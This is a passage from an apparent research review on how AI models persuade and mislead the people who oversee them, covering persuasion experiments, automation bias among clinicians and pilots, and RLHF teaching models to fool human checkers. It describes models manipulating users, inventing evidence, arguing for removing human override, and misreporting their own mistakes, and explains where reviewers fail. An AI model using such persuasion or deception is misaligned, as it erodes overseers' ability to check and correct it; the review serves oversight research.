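Arguing for the truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. People who had been drawn towards a theory also believed it less than they had at the start after a second conversation in which a model rebutted the false claims. But they received this correction immediately, from researchers who knew exactly which claims were false, and overseers can't count on corrections that are so prompt and well informed.

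A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting the theory to 4.6 points, which was still statistically significant, and left the effect of arguing against it almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. Without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting the theory still raised belief by about 11 points. True facts without their context can evidently mislead real people, as they misled the simulated users who received selected evidence.

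The last of the four experiments gives some reason to think accountability helps. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When a model had argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When a model had argued for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with each of the four models, and none of the rises was statistically significant. People were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they privately believed. An evaluator who signs a published report may show the same caution, but only the developer is likely to see an annotator's choice between two answers.

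### Ability to persuade and willingness to try

A model's ability to persuade is how much it can change people's beliefs when it tries, and its propensity to persuade is how often it tries. A laboratory needs to measure both, because a very persuasive model poses little danger to its overseers if it never misleads anyone, while a less persuasive one that constantly misleads them may be quite dangerous.

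Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was explicitly instructed to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was not given those instructions and was told not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards with equally one-sided arguments. This comparison is demanding because it measures only what the AI adds to a biased text.

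The researchers recorded whether people strengthened an existing view or crossed over to the other side. They also offered people a chance to act, for instance by signing a petition, asking for professional advice or giving up part of a bonus. Among people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards, these percentages crossed over:

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with instructions to manipulate |
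|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

People's behaviour changed less than their beliefs. In the investment studies, about 60 percent of people who had talked to either model staked their bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 percent of those who had read the cards. More people signed petitions after talking to a model, but the increase in political donations was not statistically significant. In the health studies, neither measure of behaviour changed significantly, and participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive than participants in the other studies did. A laboratory that tested a model's persuasiveness on one subject could therefore badly misjudge how persuasive it is on another, including on claims about the model's own conduct.

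Manipulative techniques did not reliably make the model more successful. In the policy studies, the model instructed to manipulate used at least one of eight such techniques in 30.3 percent of its replies, compared with 8.8 percent for the model without that instruction, but their effects on belief and behaviour were statistically indistinguishable. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their sources of information were associated with more.

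These links between techniques and results are only correlations. A model might use fear or guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make those techniques look weaker than they are. Another AI model counted the techniques, and on deliberately difficult examples it matched human judgments only 57 percent of the time. Still, the comparison between the two groups used random assignment, and it gives laboratories a reason not to use the number of manipulative phrases in a model's transcripts to measure how much harm the model could do.

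Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured only whether models would try to persuade. They told each model to argue for a given statement to another model playing the user, and a third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. One group of statements concerned the loss of human control, for example that the user should give the model full access to a system so that no human could override it. Many leading models argued for harmful statements, and techniques for bypassing safeguards made them do so more often. No real person took part, so the study did not test whether an overseer would have agreed.

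Models differ greatly in how often they follow instructions to promote a conspiracy theory. In the last conspiracy experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was told to, and GPT-5.2 in only 21 percent. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the others, and belief among the people who talked to it fell by 14 points on average. Costello and colleagues had explicitly allowed all four models to invent evidence, so GPT-5.2's behaviour must have come from its training.

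All of these tests measure how a model responds when told to persuade. Overseers also need to know what it does when nobody has asked it to persuade, as in Opus 5's misleading answer to the accounting question. A model could refuse every request to promote a conspiracy theory and still write a misleading account of its own mistake.

### How long the effects last

The effects of a single conversation fade, but not always completely. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers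 had a detectable effect on people who had talked about Save the Children when they made a new decision about donating after four and a half months.

Helpful effects also fade. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that a conversation with an AI tutor corrected people's misconceptions better than a textbook passage at first, but much of that lead was gone two months later. Both groups still did better than people who had received no correction. Practice with an AI also doesn't necessarily make people better at telling true information from false. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who judged true and false information with an AI's help over four weeks, and found that their accuracy on new items without the AI declined.

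The fading of these effects does little to protect overseers, because many of their decisions take effect quickly. An annotator's choice can enter the training data soon after they make it, and a model may be on sale before an evaluator's misplaced confidence has faded. Overseers also talk to models repeatedly, which might renew an effect before it fades, or might equally give them more chances to catch the model out, as the quiz-takers did. The follow-up studies don't show which happens, because they measured the effects that remained after only one or a few short conversations.

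### Whether knowledge protects people

Many overseers are experts, so it matters whether expertise makes people harder to persuade. So far the evidence suggests that general knowledge of a subject helps only a little. In the 2026 policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more, a statistically significant difference. Because these figures compare the AI with human persuaders, they don't directly show how much less the better-informed group moved overall.

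*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) asked people about their expertise in physics, logic and probability, then had an AI argue with them about questions from those fields. Expertise did not predict greater resistance in any field. Of ten personality measures, the clearest predictor was need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. The paper suggests that resisting fluent, detailed arguments depends more on being willing to think them through than on knowing the field.

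Knowing about AI did not clearly help people resist persuasion either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people's ratings of their own experience and expertise with AI did not significantly predict whether a persuasive AI changed their minds. Costello and colleagues found that people who used AI more often were harder to persuade, by 4.2 points per standard deviation, while those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, by 5.4 points. Laboratory staff probably use AI more than almost anyone, and many of them have a high opinion of it, so these two tendencies may largely cancel out for them.

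Most of this evidence relies on self-reported knowledge, and someone who once took a physics course may rate themselves highly. An engineer who has spent years on the code that a model is describing is much better protected, because they may remember a fact that contradicts the description. None of these experiments tested that kind of knowledge. Their results are still a reason to doubt that a reviewer's seniority or general technical background will be enough protection, particularly when the model is describing a part of the system the reviewer doesn't know well.

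### Differences from an overseer's work

These experiments probably overstate the danger that models usually pose to overseers. Researchers instructed every model to persuade, whereas most of a model's everyday answers to evaluators involve no such instruction. The participants were members of the public who had little at stake and could not check logs or consult colleagues. They also held no firm views on many of the political issues and conspiracy theories.

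Other features of the experiments point the opposite way. A model talking to a stranger for 10 or 15 minutes has no record of success with that person, whereas an engineer may have relied on the same model every day for months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasion often works differently between people who already know and trust each other. Participants in their experiments also lost nothing by ignoring the AI, unlike an overseer who relies on it for work. Even the newest models in these experiments are older than those evaluators were testing by late 2026.

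People's beliefs about the chatbot also affect how they respond, but few of the experiments measured those beliefs. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The most committed believers often resisted by treating the chatbot as naive or gullible. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one of them told it. Wardle and colleagues argue that ratings before and after a conversation don't capture this, and that researchers may attribute people's responses to the arguments when they were really due to their judgment of the chatbot. Red-teamers' scepticism might similarly protect them from a false account, or lead them to reject a true one, as the believers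 did.

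## Experiments on professionals who receive wrong advice from AI

Doctors, pilots and military staff have worked with automated advice for decades, and researchers have tested how well they notice when it is wrong. These professionals resemble overseers more closely than the members of the public in persuasion experiments do, because they know their subject and normally have to answer for their decisions. In many of these studies, the machine gives an answer or marks a spot on an image without offering an argument, and the person decides what to do.

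### Two errors first described in aviation

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Almost fifty years ago, critics warned that airlines were automating cockpits faster than anyone could understand what this demanded of pilots, according to *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026). Pilots went from flying the aircraft to watching a system fly it, and stepped in only when the system could not handle a situation. People who supervise a machine this way tend to lose track of the situation and then fail to correct the machine's errors.

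*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) defines, for military use, two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alert. An evaluator who accepts a false "test invalid" flag makes an error of commission, and one who skips a transcript that an automated monitor failed to flag makes an error of omission. Fingerprint examiners are prone to similar mistakes when a computer ranks possible matches. Pearson and colleagues report that examiners wrongly accept more candidates at the top of the list and wrongly reject more of those further down.

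Professionals also reject correct advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Counting only how often people follow advice therefore can't show whether they use it well.

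Most of the evidence now comes from medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article about infectious disease specialists' use of language models, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent this led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners.

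### Wrong and missing flags in breast screening

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In fact there was no such product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

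| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those cases wrong. The difference between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm if right suggestions helped at all. Other research compares wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below its unaided level.

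No patient's care depended on the radiologists' ratings, and real screening systems err far less often than 12 times in 40. Sánchez therefore treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of how often such advice would mislead them at work.

People may defer to human advice much as they do to AI advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. Pearson and colleagues also found no difference between the two sources when 295 people recruited online tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. On average, these people followed 30 of 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17 of 40 incorrect ones. Teaching evaluators to distrust AI may therefore miss part of the problem, since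 a colleague who passes on a model's mistake could mislead them just as easily.

Errors of omission are harder to study, but one small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the overall harm would be smaller in practice. Evaluators who read only the transcripts that a monitor has flagged cannot catch problems in the ones it missed, whereas these readers saw the whole image and could have found the cancer themselves.

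AI can still improve radiologists' results overall, even if it makes its own errors harder for them to catch. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI support caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for the standard reading by two radiologists. The rate of false alarms was the same.

### Doctors and answers with citations

To separate these two effects, researchers have to record what each person thought before seeing the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's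 answer, and could then change their own.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent: 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) measure how well the physicians told good advice from bad. They switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where their first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, a RAIR of 64.3 percent. They kept their first answer in 31 of the 48 cases where it was right and CORA's was wrong, an RSR of 64.6 percent.

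Perfect judgment would give a RAIR and an RSR of 100 percent. Someone who always followed the AI would have a RAIR of 100 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse. The physicians fell between these extremes, so they used some judgment. But the counts imply that on the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52 percent to 34 percent after they saw its answer.

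The physicians gained far more than they lost because CORA was usually right when they disagreed with it. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up only 17 right answers for CORA's wrong ones. They abandoned another 6 right answers even though CORA had agreed with them. On those figures, CORA's advice does more harm than good only if adopting one of its errors does more than about six times as much harm as a correction does good. That could easily be true when an evaluator abandons a correct judgment that a model is unsafe to release.

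The results looked very different when Chanda and colleagues split them by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

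Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when its citations looked irrelevant, and usually accepted it when the citations looked supportive. Citations were a reasonable guide, since CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time on questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations saw support, and 65.8 percent of the time on the others. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

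The right-hand column is based on only 48 decisions, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 34.8 percent figure runs from 17 to 53 percent. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it in the passages. The citations may therefore explain less of the difference than they appear to in the table. A decisive experiment would vary citation quality and answer correctness separately, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

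Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, also found that visible sources inspire trust. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases and compared a model that searched the medical literature and used other tools with the same model without tools. They preferred the tool-using model's reasoning in 84 percent of cases, most often because it cited literature and guidelines. They also ranked final answers from three systems, and placed the tool-using model first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was right and in 49 of the 205 where it was wrong. Those 49 cases are weak evidence of excessive trust, because the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong.

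Reports by coding agents often cite evidence too, such as log lines, file names and test results. These are usually easier to check than medical literature, but a real log line about the right test may not show that the test was broken. An evaluator who confirms only that the line exists makes the same mistake as a physician who accepts a passage because it is on topic.

### Training and experience

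Training in AI use does not reliably prevent these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

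Physicians who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did not lower scores on the three unaltered ones, scores on the altered cases fell by about twice as much as the averages. About 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Everyone in the trial had the training, as Sánchez points out, so it may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

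*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest study of automation bias in national security, suggests that knowing about AI can help, but that knowing a little may be worse than knowing nothing. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

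People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the moderate group as overconfidence among people who know just enough about AI to think they understand it.

These percentages measure how often people switched answers, not how often they erred, since people should change a wrong answer when given good advice. A better measure of their judgment is the proportion of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one. Among people who had done poorly in practice rounds, that proportion rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. But the survey set a low bar for a strong background. It counted things like programming experience, using AI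 applications and having heard about AI in the news, and only 25 of about 9,000 people fully answered both knowledge questions. Laboratory engineers know far more about AI than most of these people, so it would be risky to assume that the trend extends to them.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. All cadets study military technology and the responsible use of AI, which may explain the difference. Selection may also explain it, because the academy chooses its students and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The public sample came from nine countries and had completed the survey years earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot.

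Experience in the task seems to protect people more consistently than general knowledge of AI, as the radiologists' results suggest. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging decisions, found much lower odds of automation bias among radiology residents at the higher of two training levels (odds ratio 0.09), though the estimate comes from only 20 residents. People's ratings of their own expertise predicted little in the persuasion experiments, but a radiologist's years of reading mammograms are a much better measure of the relevant skill.

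### A trial in which wrong advice did little harm

The results of one recent trial are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases from tissue images, once with an AI model's help and once without, at least four weeks apart. With the model's help, accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 percent across 5,264 pairs of readings. The model was wrong in 120 of these pairs, but a pathologist who had been right without the model adopted its wrong diagnosis in only 12, or 0.2 percent of all pairs.

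Harm was rare mainly because the model was rarely wrong. In 93 of the 120 readings with a wrong prediction, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it. The pathologist had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of those, and had been right in the other 12. Only 26 of the 120 readings ended with a correct diagnosis. Even if the pathologists had been right about all 26 on their own, their RSR would be 26 out of 38, or 68 percent, about the same as that of the physicians who used CORA. The pathologists may have been no better than those physicians at resisting wrong advice, and may just have received less of it.

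With the AI's help, the pathologists still got about 440 readings wrong, and in roughly 340 of those they did not follow the AI's correct diagnosis. A hospital using this model would gain more from persuading its pathologists to accept good advice than from making them warier of the AI. The same could be true of a laboratory with a reliable tool for finding bugs.

The AI also increased agreement among the pathologists, from 0.55 to 0.76 on a standard scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Their average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10. The greater agreement was usually an improvement, because they were agreeing on the right answer. But where the model was wrong, most readings repeated its error, so a second pathologist using the same model would have been a poor check on the first. Shared evidence limits the accuracy of juries in the same way.

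### Why rare errors are hard to catch

When an AI becomes more accurate, its users see fewer errors, but the remaining ones can be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Part of the reason is statistical. If an AI is wrong with probability p, and wrongly rejecting its answer is as bad as wrongly accepting it, a reviewer should reject the answer only when the evidence against it is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. This threshold is about 2.3 with 12 errors in 40, as in the mammogram experiment, about 43 at the error rate in the lung trial, and 499 with one error in 500. A slightly odd detail therefore justifies suspicion in the mammogram experiment but almost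 never when only one answer in 500 is wrong. When errors are that rare, even an ideal reviewer would accept most of the wrong answers that show only faint signs of error.

Overseers should use a much lower threshold when a missed fault would do serious harm. If accepting a bad answer is 100 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, and one answer in 500 is wrong, the threshold falls from 499 to about 5. The lower threshold produces many more false alarms. A reviewer with a deadline may gradually return to the higher one, because false alarms take up time immediately while a missed fault may never be discovered.

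Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Someone who monitors an AI for hours without finding an error also gets no practice at recognising errors, and may lose skill. At four centres in Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies performed without AI before the centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

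People who see only one case at a time can miss even frequent errors. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when researchers checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays. It had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians who see alerts one patient at a time cannot easily judge a model's overall accuracy. An overseer who approves an agent's work piece by piece has the same difficulty.

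People who use a coding agent that asks permission before each action can quickly get into the habit of saying yes. Suppose the agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful. A user who approves everything will be right 99.8 percent of the time and make a mistake every two or three days on average, and they may never hear about most of those mistakes. Refusing a request stops the work at once. To find out whether users are careless, a laboratory would need to know how often they approve harmful requests. A high overall approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests deserve approval.

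### What carries over to evaluators

Evaluators have two advantages over the professionals in these experiments. They are sceptical and already think a problem is likely, so they need less evidence to conclude that there is one. They are also focused on the model itself, whereas the radiologists were looking for cancer, so checking the AI's opinion competed with their main task.

This advantage shrinks when evaluators use a second model to test the first. They may be suspicious of the model under test but still trust the one that summarises its transcripts or grades its answers, which puts them in much the same position as a physician using CORA. They may also lack the protection of writing down their own answer first, as the physician did, because nobody can form an independent view of 10,000 transcripts before reading the summary.

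People defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI helps with mammograms, where a doctor can look at the marked spot, but did not measurably help 50 physicians reason through complex written cases in a trial of GPT-4. The same pattern probably applies to people who evaluate AI systems. An evaluator should handle a flag on one line of a transcript fairly well, but will be more tempted to trust a statement that a model showed no deception in a month of use, because it is much harder to check.

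The error rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often an evaluator will make mistakes, because participants in several of the studies received wrong advice far more often than reviewers of a capable agent's daily work would. The same was true of the quiz in which Claude argued for wrong answers. Reviewing an agent's daily work is more like watching an autopilot than like red-teaming, where the evaluator is looking for faults. The same engineer may do both in one week, and being alert while red-teaming doesn't guarantee being alert during routine review.

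## Experiments on people who label, rate and check AI outputs

In some experiments, people do nearly the same work as annotators and evaluators. They look at a model's output and decide whether it is right, which label fits it, or whether to accept a suggestion. Most participants were crowdworkers, freelancers or students, as many paid annotators are. In most studies, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the mistakes participants missed.

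### Training a model for human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without saying which was which.

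Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it and write their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
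|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; people's ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, participants ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes with the trained model, though they had not become careless. The programmers spent slightly longer on each of its programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

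None of this requires a model that aims to deceive. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests available for each problem. Suppose a problem is so hard that all the model's attempts are wrong, but one in ten passes the two simple tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier RLHF example, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of a passing program by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Nearly every attempt would then pass the simple tests, though all would still be wrong. Real training stops well short of that, but it pushes in the same direction.

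The trained model's outputs fit this explanation. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a participant wrote, whereas wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first. Its code was also harder to read, so participants depended more on their tests. On the reading questions, it produced more convincing made-up evidence, including invented quotations full of economic statistics. Its arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent. Before RLHF, the model had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

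The programming result has two weaknesses. It rests on ten people, and the reward came from tests the researchers chose to imitate human checking, not from human ratings. The tests were a fairly good imitation, though, since their results correlated with participants' verdicts almost as well as another participant's verdicts did (0.59 compared with 0.63).

Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct by the best available standard, which for programs meant passing every test. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. Developers can avoid much of this problem where they have thorough tests, but they have none for many of the things overseers judge, such as a model's explanation of why it broke a rule.

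A detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception did not help either. One had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs written by a "sleeper agent", a model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a certain trigger. A similar detector did little better than guessing on the models that Wen and colleagues had trained in the ordinary way. A laboratory that tests its detectors only on planted deception could easily overestimate how well they find persuasive errors that arise from ordinary training.

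Later work partly supports these findings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48 percent increase. In one set of tasks, the model also used much more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Approval and misleading language rose together, but these results don't measure how many mistakes people missed as a result. In the political persuasion experiments of 2025, choosing replies for their persuasiveness similarly lowered the share of accurate claims. Wen and colleagues' figures come from models with only 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards, so the effect in a current model could be larger or smaller.

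### Checking a model that is usually right

Overseers usually have some idea how reliable a model is before they check its work. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reproduced this by telling participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. Their questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would already know the answers.

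In the first study, 192 crowdworkers each answered four two-option questions. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read two arguments written by the AI, one for each option. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

Participants were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model. They would have scored 75 percent by copying its answers. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. People who had read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer, roughly tripling the odds they gave it on average, while the others multiplied them by five. This made them less gullible, but it made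 their stated probabilities less accurate overall, because the model was usually right.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them ended with the right answer. The researchers read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 the model had argued for the right answer this time. Another 12 correct answers were due to luck, slips or outside knowledge. In the remaining 40 conversations, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from what it said. Skilful questioning therefore exposed only about a fifth of the model's errors, and it would probably expose fewer in a model whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

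The second study gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each one, they recorded a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without using AI. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time. Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

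These participants were also no more accurate on average than the model, even after as much as 16 hours of research each. They got 74 percent right without the list and 73 percent with it. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions on the lists would be useful to a non-expert.

Doing their own research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became surer of an answer's conclusion whenever they found a page that supported any part of the answer. Participants did move less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their research was of some use. Some of the misplaced confidence may have come from confusing web pages. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign some people to do their research before seeing GPT-4's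 answer.

A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without any AI and got 73 percent right. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 participants in the main study. Two got 88 and 90 percent, better than anyone in the main study, while two others got 50 and 58 percent. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so its results can't prove much, but they suggest that seeing the model's answer first may pull everyone towards the model's own accuracy. That would help weak reviewers and hold back strong ones, who are the most likely to catch what the model missed.

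Recchia and colleagues warn that an evaluator may have this bias without reading any answer, because someone checking whether a model is safe can guess what it would say about itself.

In a 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. A reanalysis of the conversations by Recchia and colleagues suggests that many participants answered when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. On factual questions, people who ended with the right answer had sent fewer messages than people who ended with the wrong one (4.5 compared with 5.6, and 3.6 compared with 5.8 in a repeat of the experiment). If skilful questioning had produced the gain, longer conversations should have gone better.

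That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose someone is sure of the answer to 30 percent of the questions and copies a model that is right on 70 percent of the rest. They will get 79 percent right. If the model improves to 95 percent, the score is 96.5 percent, so the person adds only 1.5 points. The person adds nothing once the model correctly answers every question they know the answer to.

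The reanalysis also has gaps. Some conversations may have been long only because the questions were hard. On a second task, which tested reading comprehension, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy, so copying may not explain the gain there. Still, the reanalysis suggests that laboratories should compare any method of oversight with simply deferring to the model, especially on questions the model gets wrong.

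### Labels that start as AI suggestions

Annotators often review AI-suggested labels because this seems quicker than choosing labels from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how this practice changes the resulting labels. They hired 410 crowdworkers, who made over 7,000 annotations of quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. The main experiment used quotes about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

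Annotators working alone chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, they chose between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. They followed most of the suggestions even when told that these came from an AI.

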